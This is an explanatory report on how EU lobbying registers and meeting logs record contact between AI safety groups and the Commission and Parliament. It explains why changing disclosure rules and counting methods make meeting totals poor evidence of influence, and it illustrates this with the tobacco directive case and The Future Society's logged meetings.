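# Lobbying registers and meeting logs as evidence of AI safety groups' access in Brussels

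## How EU institutions record their meetings with lobbyists

The European Union (EU) makes its laws through three institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text. Companies, trade associations, charities and campaign groups lobby all three, and the institutions publish two kinds of record of this lobbying. The Transparency Register is a public database in which lobbying organisations describe themselves, their staff and their finances. A meeting log lists the meetings that a Commission official or an MEP has held with such organisations. Journalists and watchdog groups count the entries in both and use the totals as evidence of who has access to policymakers.

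These records include a few AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society. AI safety groups are non-profits concerned mainly with severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI. Much of their work in Brussels has focused on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and meeting counts are one of the few public measures of how often they reached the people who wrote it.

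The rules on disclosing meetings changed several times between 2021 and 2026, while the EU was negotiating and then amending the AI Act, so meeting counts from 2022 and 2026 do not measure the same thing. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the three institutions agreed on its content in December 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in spring 2024. A voluntary Code of Practice followed in July 2025, setting out how providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) can meet their duties under the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a law that delays and changes parts of the Act, and Parliament and the Council agreed on it in 2026.

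### The Transparency Register

Parliament and the Commission set up their joint register in 2011. The Council became an observer in 2014 and a full partner in 2021, as three officials who help to run the register told lobbyists in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025). All three institutions agreed the present rules in the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, in force since 1 July that year. No law obliges lobbyists to register, although the agreement's full title includes the word "mandatory". Instead, each institution decides what to refuse to those who are unregistered, such as a meeting with a commissioner or a pass to Parliament's buildings. The officials call this conditionality.

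A registrant gives its address, its fields of interest, the EU laws it is trying to affect, the networks it belongs to and any EU grants towards its running costs. It estimates its lobbying staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), counting each person as 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a full-time job. The database automatically adds any seats the organisation holds on Commission expert groups and the names of its people who hold Parliament passes.

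The financial part of the form depends on whose interests the registrant claims to represent. A company or trade association estimates its annual spending on EU lobbying and picks a bracket, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. A consultancy or law firm declares what each client pays it. Since 20 September 2021, an organisation that declares itself non-commercial has not had to state a lobbying budget. Instead, it gives its total budget and its main types of funding, and names any contributor who supplied more than a tenth of that budget, if the sum was above €10,000.

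This makes it hard to compare an AI safety group with a technology company. Suppose a research charity has a budget of €5 million and one full-time lobbyist in Brussels. Its register entry will show both figures, but readers can't work out from them how much the charity spends on lobbying. A software firm with one lobbyist will report a bracket for its lobbying spending, though watchdogs doubt many of these, and won't report its total budget. The only measure of resources in both entries is the number of full-time equivalent (FTE) lobbyists, which each organisation estimates for itself.

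A joint Secretariat, staffed by officials of the three institutions, reads every application before activating an entry and later re-checks some entries. Registrants remain responsible for the accuracy of their entries. If a registrant breaks the register's code of conduct, the Secretariat can remove it from the register and bar it from returning for up to two years, but the agreement does not provide for fines.

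### What the auditors found in 2024

In April 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published a special report on the register, covering mainly 2019 to 2022. It concluded that the register offers useful but limited information. Noestlinger's Reuters article *EU auditors say lobbyists can easily slip under bloc's radar* put the main finding more bluntly: lobbyists can easily bypass the rules.

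According to Belga News Agency's *Court of Auditors warns of inadequate rules for lobbyists at European institutions*, the auditors thought the checks on entries too weak, mainly because non-profits funded by others might not disclose their funders. Table.Media's *Court of Auditors* (2024) explained that an NGO can claim to represent only its own interests or those of its members, in which case it falls under the same financial rules as a company and no longer has to name its funders. For anyone studying AI safety groups, many of which depend on large donors, this is a more serious gap than a wrong FTE figure. The auditors also found that the register's website was poorly suited to public scrutiny, and that lobbyists could meet any official below the rank of director-general, which meant most of the staff, without registering. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU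 bodies, had separately criticised the Secretariat for failing to carry out meaningful investigations.

The Brussels Times' *Auditors slam EU's untransparent transparency register* lists better data checks among the Court's four recommendations. According to Navarro and colleagues, the Secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024, and more than 6,000 applications but only about 1,800 existing entries in 2025, up to mid-November. The growth in applications seems to have left staff less time to check existing entries. These figures don't show how many errors the staff found.

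The loophole in how the register categorises registrants appears to remain. The 2021 agreement was due for review by 2 July 2025, but the blank forms that the register's staff posted in the Transparency Register's *Documents* list in July 2026 still divide registrants into the same three groups: own or members' interests, clients' interests, and non-commercial interests. The institutions have done much more about meetings with officials below director-general.

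### The Commission's logs

In November 2014 the Commission decided to publish records of the meetings that commissioners, their cabinets (a commissioner's personal staff) and directors-general (the heads of its departments) hold with lobbyists. Most watchdogs mean these meetings when they count "high-level meetings". The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns for more transparent lobbying, estimated that the requirement applied to around 400 people.

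Far more Commission officials now have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. On 4 December 2024 the Commission adopted two decisions, which have applied since 1 January 2025. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024), every official in a management post, down to head of unit, may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish each meeting within two weeks. Minutes are also compulsory and must cover the main points, the positions expressed and any conclusions. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) made minutes compulsory for commissioners and their cabinets. Before 2025 the public log did not include any account of what people said at meetings.

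Each entry gives the date, the place, the official's name, the organisation's name and a subject line, but doesn't name the person who represented the organisation. In September 2024 someone requested the papers on a meeting between a commissioner's cabinet and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy consultancy and think tank, and received them with the names of the institute's staff blacked out. The Ombudsman suggested that the European Commission could at least ask lobbyists whether they objected to being named. The Commission refused, saying that its new rules forbid publishing such names and that the views a visitor expresses are the organisation's. An entry for the Future of Life Institute therefore doesn't show whether its president or a junior analyst attended.

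The Commission stopped sorting meetings by topic in 2024 (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access*). Anyone who wants to count meetings "on AI" now has to search the free text of the subject line, and the count depends on the search words. A meeting about "digital policy" or "simplification" may have been entirely about the AI Act.

Many contacts with lobbyists are never logged. Both decisions define a meeting as an encounter that one side has organised, which excludes emails, position papers, and chance or purely social meetings. Officials below head of unit, including many who draft the texts, keep no public log. The decisions also exempt meetings in which an organisation responds to a direct and specific request from the Commission for "factual information, data or expertise". This exemption could be wide for groups that offer technical expertise. If a manager asks a safety researcher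 how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the researcher answers in a meeting, the manager may not have to publish it.

Group consultations are another gap. The Commission is revising its rules for preparing legislation, and according to *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), the new version sets no transparency or registration requirements for targeted consultations such as "reality checks". Kergueno and colleagues campaign for stricter rules, and they were writing about a law on companies' sustainability duties. But the framework they criticise applies to Commission proposals generally, including any on AI.

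### Parliament, the Council and the national governments

On 31 January 2019, EU Reporter recorded, MEPs voted to require members in three roles to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists: rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a law; shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups; and committee chairs. Publication was optional for other MEPs. Parliament extended the duty to all MEPs and their assistants in response to the 2022 Qatargate scandal, in which Qatar and Morocco are accused of bribing decision-makers in Parliament. Qatar denies wrongdoing, and Morocco has complained of judicial harassment. The extension took effect in November 2023, a few weeks before the deal on the AI Act, so for most of the negotiation MEPs outside those three roles did not have to disclose meetings with AI safety groups or technology companies.

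MEPs' logs are less detailed than the Commission's and include no minutes. Parliament recommends, but does not require, that its members meet only registered lobbyists. MEPs enter organisations' names as free text, which makes matching the logs to the register laborious. The register's website now displays the MEP meetings that it can link to an organisation.

Parliament added two rules in 2025. Since 1 September 2025, the managers who run its administration may meet lobbyists on parliamentary business only if the lobbyists are registered, and must declare each meeting within thirty days (European Parliament, 2025). They too write no minutes for publication. The political groups, whose advisers do much of the detailed work on amendments, may adopt the same rules for their staff but need not. The second rule bears more directly on influence. Under the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's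 Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input* (2025), a rapporteur must annex to the report a list of the lobbyists and foreign authorities whose input went into it. The list gives only names, so readers can't tell from it which parts of the report an organisation contributed to.

The public learns very little about the Council's meetings with lobbyists. A lobbyist has to register before meeting its Secretary-General or a director-general, attending a thematic briefing or speaking at a public event, but these officials only run the Council's administration. National ministries and the member states' permanent representations (their embassies to the EU) decide what position each government takes, and the 2021 agreement lets each member state choose whether to apply the register's principles to them. An organisation that persuades a minister in Paris or Berlin may therefore change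 the Council's position without appearing in any EU log. The Council takes that position into the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the three institutions settle the final text of a law.

A proposed directive would do little about this, because it would not cover companies or charities that lobby on their own account. It deals with lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries, and the Council agreed its position on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). Anyone who lobbies for a foreign government would have to register, and the member state whose officials are lobbied would enforce the rule (The Brussels Times, *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns*, 2026). Talks with Parliament have yet to start.

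### What a request for documents can add

The institutions publish the register and the meeting logs on their own initiative. People can request other documents held by Parliament, the Council and the Commission, such as minutes, briefing notes, slides and the emails that arranged a meeting, under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. An applicant who gets nothing, or too little, can ask for a review and then go to the Ombudsman or the EU's courts. In *Documents on new access rules*, the journalist Fanta (2025) asked Parliament's administration for the papers behind a change in the rules on entering Parliament's premises and received documents. An individual MEP's own notes are mostly unavailable, because under Parliament's rules they become Parliament documents only once the MEP formally tables them. Requests to national governments fall under each country's own laws.

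A request for documents can produce only what an official wrote down and kept. In August 2023, one applicant asked the Commission for all documents on 58 meetings. For 38, the Commission pointed to replies or documents it had already given. After a review, it held at least one document for twelve of the other 20 meetings, including minutes for seven, and nothing for the remaining eight. The applicant complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission replied that taking minutes was only an internal recommendation at the time, dating from January 2021, and that a quick look at its files had found documents for the vast majority of the more than 100 meetings the same person had asked about. While drafting that reply, it also found minutes of three meetings with the car industry that its earlier searches had missed.

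The reply "no document held" is therefore weak evidence that nobody took notes, and no evidence of what the parties discussed. This applies to the whole negotiation of the AI Act, which took place when minutes were optional. Requests for documents should matter less for meetings since January 2025, because managers and cabinets have to publish minutes, but related emails and slides are still released only on request.

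### Why the counts jumped after 2024

Most of the totals in circulation come from a few watchdogs. Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption movement, runs Integrity Watch EU, a website that copies the official meeting data every day and makes them searchable. LobbyFacts, a project of Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl, combines register entries with high-level meetings. For example, the 2026 "lobby league" (LobbyControl, 2026) used LobbyFacts to identify the 173 companies and industry associations that declare €1 million or more a year, and added up their declarations to get €381.75 million.

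The meeting totals below all come from Integrity Watch EU, as reported in three articles by its analyst: Kergueno (2022), *Who has been lobbying the European Commission*; the 2025 article already mentioned; and Kergueno (2026), *Who really has the EU's ear*. The cut-off of 7 April 2025 comes from *Who has the Commission had meetings with*, which Trindade Pereira wrote for Euronews.

| Institution | Period | Entries | Who had to publish |
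|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 2014–2019 | 27,090 | Commissioners, cabinets, directors-general |
| Commission | December 2019 to July 2022 | 14,397 | The same |
| Commission | December 2024 to 7 April 2025 | 5,813 | The same, plus all managers from January 2025 |
| Commission | December 2024 to 27 April 2026 | 27,523 | The same, plus all managers from January 2025 |
| Parliament | 2019–2024 | 64,151 | Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs; all MEPs from November 2023 |
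| Parliament | June 2024 to 27 April 2026 | 63,518 | All MEPs and their assistants |

The present Commission logged 5,813 meetings in under seventeen months, more than either of the previous two Commissions logged in a full term, though only slightly more than the earlier of the two. The previous Commission logged 2,183 over a similar stretch of its term. In 2025, Kergueno attributed the difference to new rules that covered some 1,100 more officials, rather than to a surge in lobbying.

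The arithmetic supports him. If about 400 people published their meetings before and about 1,500 do now, the number of officials keeping a log nearly quadrupled while the number of entries rose 2.7 times, so entries per official fell. That doesn't show that lobbying fell either, since a head of unit presumably meets fewer lobbyists than a commissioner's cabinet does, and managers' meetings counted for only part of the period. The baseline is also unreliable, because if the "similar stretch" was the opening months of the previous Commission, it included the first weeks of the pandemic.

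Even under the new rules, the rate rose from about 45 entries a day up to 7 April 2025 to about 56 a day in the year after. Lobbying may have increased, but there are other possible reasons. The earlier period includes December 2024, before the managers' duty began, and a new Commission takes some weeks to settle in. Officials may also have become better at filing. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

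Meeting totals also depend on what counts as one meeting. Integrity Watch EU splits each Commission meeting by the organisations present, so a round table with twelve companies adds twelve to the total. This is a sensible way to measure how many organisations attended, but the total can rise because officials hold larger meetings, even if they spend no more time with lobbyists. Counting by official also inflates the total. In the 2022 figures, the attendances of commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general add up to 15,678, against 14,397 meetings, presumably because more than one of them attended some meetings.

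The jump for Parliament is similar in size, from roughly 1,070 entries a month in the previous term to nearly 2,900 in the present one. The duty to publish meetings also grew over this period. For more than four of the previous term's five years, most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings, so the total for those years combines compulsory entries with voluntary ones.

The register has also grown. Of the 17,269 organisations on it in April 2026, 4,112 had joined in 2025, a surge that Kergueno attributes mainly to the new conditions for meetings. A Transparency Register notice, *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024), had warned that unregistered organisations would no longer be able to meet any Commission manager. Many of the newcomers may have been lobbying for years without registering. Kergueno also says that there used to be only hundreds of new registrations a year,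 which is hard to reconcile with the 3,536 applications that the Secretariat checked in 2024. He may have counted only organisations that are still registered, which would understate the number of new registrations in every earlier year.

A group with ten Commission entries in 2022 and forty in 2026 may have had the same amount of contact in both years, since only the later figure includes managers' meetings. A fair comparison counts only meetings with commissioners, cabinets and directors-general in both years. A lack of entries before 2025 is even weaker evidence of a lack of contact, because a head of unit who saw a group every month in 2022 had no duty to publish any of those meetings.

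## Why access is not the same as influence

Even a complete meeting log would show only who got to talk to whom. Whether those conversations changed a law is a separate question, which political scientists study with different terms and methods.

### Access, success and influence

*Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (Bouwen, 2002) explains access as an exchange. The EU institutions need information to make policy, and lobbyists get access by supplying the information that a particular institution wants. Bouwen calls this information "access goods". He was writing about companies and trade associations, but the idea also fits AI safety groups, which have few members or jobs to speak for and mostly offer technical knowledge. On this account, a meeting suggests that an official thought a group had something useful to say, but the official may still have ignored its advice.

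The political scientists Binderkrantz and Pedersen define access as getting past a gatekeeper, such as an official who decides whom to see, so an unanswered email doesn't count. Who initiated a meeting also matters, because an official's invitation is harder to get than a meeting the group asked for, but EU meeting logs list both in the same way.

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. To show that a group had influence, a researcher has to argue that the decision would have been different without the group.

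Saying that a group succeeded is a weaker claim than saying it had influence, and people often confuse the two. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) defines success as a decision bringing policy closer to what the group wanted, whatever the reason, including luck. A group can therefore have plenty of access and no success, or get everything it wanted without meeting anyone.

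### Three ways to measure influence

Most studies of influence in the EU use process-tracing, which means following a single decision step by step. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it did, whom it reached and how those people responded, then checks whether the result matches the group's demands. Dür gives the example of Cowles's work on the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles argued that the Round Table helped get the Act passed, because it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted.

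A researcher who knows one case well can weigh other explanations for the outcome and put awkward questions to the people involved. But the evidence usually has gaps. If a crucial conversation took place in private, a strict researcher may conclude that the group had no influence when there is merely no record of it. Interviews don't solve this, because lobbyists like to claim credit and decision-makers like to deny being swayed. Researchers also disagree about how much influence counts as a lot. In one case that Dür describes, an oil companies' forum prevented the creation of an EU compensation fund for oil pollution, which it had vehemently opposed. The case study still rated the forum as not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

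A simpler method is to survey "attributed influence", with groups rating themselves or each other, or outside experts rating them. Such surveys are cheap to run, and the answers can cover every channel of influence, including press campaigns and pressure on national governments. However, they measure reputations. Dür notes that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power over EU trade policy. Some groups play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents into organising. Experts may just repeat the common view that big companies are powerful. The same caution applies when an AI safety group tells donors that it changed a law, or when a critic of the group says so.

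The remaining method, preference attainment, compares the outcome with what each group wanted. Researchers can apply it to many laws at once, and it can detect influence that doesn't appear in any log. Public consultations are one source of evidence about what each group wanted. For example, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, coded 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultations on AI and found that businesses favoured laxer rules than other organisations did. But a group may use its submission as a bargaining position and ask for more than it expects to get.

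Preference attainment gives a group's minor and major wishes equal weight unless the researcher adjusts for their importance. A group that wins on only a fifth of the issues may have won on all the issues it cared about most. The bigger problem is that an outcome can match a group's wishes for reasons unrelated to the group.

### An example with numbers

Suppose negotiators are deciding how strict a rule on AI models should be, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 100 (the strictest version proposed). The draft is at 20, a campaign group wants 80, and the final law is at 60. The group was 60 points from the draft and is 20 points from the law, so it has gained 40 points. Schneider and Baltz, whose work Dür reviews, used the same subtraction to compare a national ministry's first position with the position its government finally took.

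| Organisation | What it wants | Distance from draft | Distance from law | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group that lobbied for a year | 80 | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Ally that did nothing | 80 | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Moderate group that did nothing | 60 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Trade association that lobbied for a year | 10 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The silent ally gets the same score as the group that did the work, because any organisation that wanted 60 or more gets +40. The score shows which side an organisation was on and how far the law moved, but not who moved it.

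Measuring the campaign group's influence requires knowing where the law would have ended up without it. If the law would have reached 60 anyway, because governments had already decided to tighten the rule, the group had no influence. If it would have ended up at 35, the group moved it by 25 points. The trade association's score of −40 could be just as misleading. If the law had been heading for 90 until the association stepped in, the association would have pulled the result 30 points its way. Political scientists call such defensive work counteractive lobbying.

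Nobody can observe what would have happened without a group's lobbying, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence. Dür thinks that process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and he recommends combining methods. For an AI safety group, a meeting log can only help show contact with someone able to change the text. A good case for influence would also need a record of what the group wanted before the text changed, a text that moved the group's way, and some reason to think that others wouldn't have moved it anyway.

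### Why a count can mislead

Lobbyists and politicians often meet because they already agree. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) cites earlier research finding that lobbyists tend to avoid unfriendly legislators when Parliament is amending a law. DeSmog's *Revealed* (2023) examined the meeting records of six centre-right MEPs who worked on farm policy. One of them, Franc Bogovič of Slovenia, replied that he was a farmer and an agricultural engineer with his own views, and said, "I really don't need their opinion on this." Bogovič has an obvious motive to say so, but if he is right, his meetings with the farm lobby did little to change his mind.

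Meetings between allies can still affect a law, because a friendly MEP may need wording for an amendment. When Parliament was amending the EU's data protection law, a project called LobbyPlag traced amendments that MEPs had copied from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, and others copied from privacy groups. Copied text is much better evidence of influence than a meeting, but the MEP may have already wanted the change and only needed the lobbyist to draft it.

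A high number of meetings may also mean that a group is losing. A group that likes a draft has little reason to ask for meetings, while one that faces defeat may ask for many. Dür points to farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform. The lobbies may then get much of what they want with little visible effort. Groups also need to show their members or funders that they are active, so some lobbying is not mainly about the law.

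Counting meetings gives each one the same weight. One working session with the official who is drafting an article may matter more than twenty courtesy calls, but the calls add twenty times as much to the total. Groups also work in coalitions. If five organisations agree on a position and send one to present it, only that one appears in the log. A researcher who counts meetings will overstate that organisation's influence and miss the other four.

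Influence over the agenda is even harder to see. If lobbyists persuade the Commission not to propose a rule, there is no draft to compare with a final text, and perhaps no subject line to search for. Groups may also have shaped a proposal before the Commission published it, and so have less to do afterwards. A count that starts at publication would make them look inactive.

Some of the variation in counts comes from how people fill in the logs. EUmatrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* found that the 15 Finnish MEPs had reported more meetings than the 53 Polish ones. The Finns may meet more lobbyists, or the Poles may report a smaller share of their meetings. MEPs are only required to publish scheduled meetings. In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, Schmoland, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov and colleagues want Parliament to remove this limit.

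Data on who enters Parliament's buildings hint at what the logs miss. According to The Good Lobby's *The fossil fuel lobby machines playbook*, the campaign group Reclaim Finance counted 22,158 entries by lobbyists over 16 weeks in late 2025. More than 60 per cent of the visits by fossil-fuel lobbyists matched no declared meeting. Some of these visitors may have come for a public hearing, so the figure does not measure secret meetings.

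### Why counts are still useful

Meeting logs are public, so anyone can check a count against the original entries. The entries are also hard to fake, because an official has little reason to publish a meeting that never happened and a lobbyist can't add one to the official's log. Interviews and press releases lack these safeguards. Officials have the same duty to publish whether the visitor is a software company or a charity, so a researcher can compare the two within one log and one period.

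Careful users of lobbying data limit what they claim. China Observers' *How China related stakeholders engage with members of the European Parliament* uses meetings to show which MEPs attracted the most contact and which China-linked organisations sought it, but explicitly doesn't treat them as evidence of influence. Ruohonen made a similar choice when he compared the money and staff of privacy lobbyists. He wrote that counting resources avoids the problem of measuring power but reduces "depth and realism".

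### Do meetings go with agreement?

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, tested whether MEPs meet the organisations whose views resemble their own. They collected nearly 49,000 position papers from the websites of 2,558 trade associations, unions and non-governmental organisations, along with MEPs' speeches and about 89,000 amendments from the 2014 to 2019 term. They used language models to summarise the texts and software to measure how close in meaning each MEP's texts were to each organisation's papers, then took the closest match as the score for that pair.

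The researchers then checked the scores against meetings declared in the following term, which began in 2019, for 125 re-elected MEPs and 565 organisations. When comparing a pair that met with a pair that had no declared meeting, the best version of the method gave the pair that met the higher score about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So declared meetings follow shared views to some extent.

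Much of this success may, however, come from busy organisations meeting busy MEPs. The researchers also tried a crude rule that ignored what the texts said and multiplied the number of an organisation's position papers by the number of an MEP's amendments. It picked the right pair about 72 per cent of the time. Taking the content of the texts into account improved on that modestly.

The MEPs had made their speeches and tabled their amendments before the declared meetings, so those meetings can't have caused the agreement. The result fits the view that lobbyists seek out politicians who already agree with them. It doesn't rule out influence, because the same organisations may have met the same MEPs before 2019, when few MEPs had to publish their meetings. Suresh and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove influence. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position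 papers, so the study can't be used to compare an AI safety group with Google or OpenAI.

### Does lobbying effort go with success?

Lobbying over the 2014 Tobacco Products Directive, an EU law on how companies make and sell cigarettes, is unusually well documented. Peeters, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*, traced it through 581 documents released under freedom-of-information rules, 28 leaked papers from the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, and four interviews. The company employed more than 160 lobbyists, while health groups in Brussels had the equivalent of five full-time staff working on the law. By August 2012, before the proposal reached Parliament, the company's lobbyists had met 257 of the 754 MEPs.

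A much smaller number of contacts may have mattered more. Between 2010 and 2012, the tobacco industry had at least twelve undisclosed meetings or similar contacts with the top of the Commission (its Secretariat-General, its Legal Service and the president's cabinet). In August 2012 the heads of the Secretariat-General and the Legal Service asked the health department to delay the proposal, partly because of doubts about its legal basis, an argument Philip Morris had planned to use. Emails suggest that the health department then removed plain packaging and a ban on shop displays, two of the measures the company most wanted to stop.

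Peeters and colleagues conclude that the industry's access helped it weaken and delay the proposal. The sequence of events supports this conclusion, though the officials may have had legal doubts of their own. No public log would have shown these contacts, since the Commission began publishing records of its high-level meetings only in late 2014. The researchers also linked well over a hundred other associations to the campaign, so a count of the company's own meetings would have missed much of its lobbying.

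The same research team measured the outcome separately in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance* (Costa, Gilmore and colleagues, 2014). They used a program that scores a text by its vocabulary, from 0 for words typical of tobacco companies to 1 for words typical of health groups. The Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 proposal 0.45 and the final law 0.40. This is a shift towards the industry's language, but some of it may come from the differences between a consultation paper and a law. The changes in the rules are firmer evidence. For example, Parliament and the Council cut the size of health warnings from 75 to 65 per cent of the packet.

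Yet the law passed, and it still required larger warnings than the previous law had. The tobacco industry did better than it would have under the Commission's draft, but worse than under the old law. Peeters and colleagues think the lobbying eventually backfired, after MEPs grew warier of the industry because of the health commissioner's forced resignation in a cash-for-access scandal (he maintained his innocence) and the leak of the company's papers.

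The choice of baseline matters just as much in the broadest of these studies. Dür and colleagues examined 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. For each issue, they asked Commission officials to place each organisation, each institution, the final outcome and the policy that would have applied if no law had passed on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured success from that last point. In a dispute over tyre noise, the manufacturers wanted no tighter limits, which was also the result if no law passed. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit. The outcome was three-quarters of the way towards their position, so on this measure they gained and the manufacturers lost.

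Across all the issues, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained ground, against 39 per cent of business groups. Citizen groups are those that don't represent their members' jobs or professions, which would include most AI safety groups. Business did better on issues with little conflict (an average score of 9.6) than on contested ones (−8.7). Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen conclude in a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, that business is no more influential than other interests in shaping EU policy.

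These researchers did not count meetings, but they cite other work showing that business has better access to the EU institutions than citizen groups do. Together, the findings suggest that more access doesn't reliably bring more success. However, the researchers measure success from a baseline of no law, which makes business look weak. A company that wants no law loses whenever one passes, even if its lobbyists have removed half the text. On the typical issue in the study, the Commission's position was 70 and the outcome was 50. A company that wanted 0 gained 20 points relative to the Commission's position, but lost 50 relative to having no law.

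## What the records show for AI safety groups at the Commission

The Transparency Register has no category for AI safety groups, so anyone counting their meetings with the Commission has to start from a list of names. The choice of names affects the count, because the groups that best fit the definition appear rarely in the EU's records, while those with fuller records also work on other subjects.

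### Which groups belong on the list

The Future Society, a non-profit based in Boston, gives its mission as aligning AI through better governance. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the group's register entry as of 23 September 2024, adds that the group has concentrated on advanced AI systems since 2023. The group joined the register in September 2018, so "AI policy group" may describe its first few years there better than "AI safety group".

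The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, has a wider remit. Its *About us* page gives its purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The page lists the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons as the institute's two priorities in Europe. A meeting about weapons would add to the institute's meeting total but have nothing to do with the AI Act.

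The Centre for Future Generations is a borderline case because advanced AI is only one of its four programmes, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Two entrepreneurs, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, launched it in 2021, and it opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, according to DevelopmentAid's *ICFG*, a profile under the centre's earlier name. Its main AI proposal in 2025 was a "CERN for AI", a European research institution for trustworthy AI. Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions a meeting with the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis about a planned biotechnology law. Counting all the centre's meetings as AI safety meetings would wrongly include that one.

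ControlAI and PauseAI clearly fit the definition. ControlAI campaigns against the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. But ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists no results in Brussels. It describes work with lawmakers in Britain and Canada and plans to expand in the United States and the other G7 countries.

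The last three organisations on the list are smaller: the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute; SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on how AI companies manage risk; and Pour Demain, a think tank with Swiss origins. Pour Demain has had at least some contact in Brussels, since an MEP's log reproduced on mpoftheweek.pages.dev includes "Pour Demain Europe". An exact search for "Pour Demain" would miss that entry because of the extra word.

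### The Future Society's meetings, one by one

The Future Society has the most useful record, because its card on LobbyFacts shows every meeting behind the total. The total is seven.

| Date | Cabinet | Official | Subject | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 | Maroš Šefčovič | Dimitri Lorenzani | Strategic foresight | Video call |
| 24 August 2022 | Maroš Šefčovič | Dimitri Lorenzani | Strategic foresight | Video call |
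| 6 October 2023 | Věra Jourová | Werner Stengg | AI Act | Video call |
| 23 November 2023 | Thierry Breton | Maurits-Jan Prinz | AI Act | Video call |
| 30 November 2023 | Věra Jourová | Werner Stengg | AI Act | Video call |
| 11 March 2024 | Margrethe Vestager | Werner Stengg | Implementing the AI Act; set-up of the AI Office | Online |
| 27 June 2024 | Margrethe Vestager | Werner Stengg | AI Act governance and implementation | Brussels |

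The two entries for 24 August 2022 are almost certainly one meeting. They have the same official, subject and format, and differ only in the portfolio shown beside Šefčovič's name, which is "Energy Union" in one and "Interinstitutional Relations and Foresight" in the other.

A warning that LobbyFacts added to its cards on 1 July 2024 suggests how this happens. If the Commission changes a detail of an entry that LobbyFacts has already copied, the site seems to keep the old version and add the new one as a separate meeting. The site's operators said they were still investigating, but their explanation fits this case, because "Energy Union" was out of date by 2022. The label also appears beside a 2017 meeting of Šefčovič's cabinet in LobbyFacts' *Agora Think Tanks gGmbH* (2025), the card of a German climate think tank. The Commission probably corrected the portfolio, and LobbyFacts then stored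 the corrected entry as a second meeting.

Removing the duplicate leaves six meetings. One of these was about foresight, the practice of preparing policy for several possible futures, so five high-level meetings were clearly about AI. Because the total is so small, using the headline figure of seven would overstate the number of meetings on AI by 40 per cent.

Other possible duplicates are harder to resolve. Agora's card has two entries for 2 February 2024 with the same member of the Commission president's cabinet, one titled "climate neutral EU" and the other with a longer title ending in the same words. Someone may have edited the title, or the think tank may have had two conversations that day. On two other dates, the cabinets of Breton and Frans Timmermans each logged a meeting with Agora on an identical subject. Those could be joint meetings that both cabinets published, which would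 be correct under the rules but would still produce two entries for one conversation. Only the Commission's own records or the people who attended could settle such cases. LobbyFacts can't, because its data replicate the official sources with all their flaws, as its operators explain on its website.

All of The Future Society's recorded meetings were with cabinet staff, and none were with a commissioner or director-general. Stengg took four of the five meetings on AI. Stengg is listed under Jourová's cabinet in autumn 2023 and under Vestager's before and after, probably because responsibilities were temporarily transferred between the two commissioners. A count by cabinet would therefore suggest the group had access to three commissioners' offices on AI, when it had one regular contact and a single meeting with another official.

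Repeated meetings with one official may be worth more than scattered meetings with several. Cabinet members often know a law in detail, and an official who agrees to a fourth meeting presumably found the first three useful. But Stengg was not hard for lobbyists to reach. One Brussels consultancy's card shows four meetings with him between July 2023 and September 2024, one of them about industrial chemicals.

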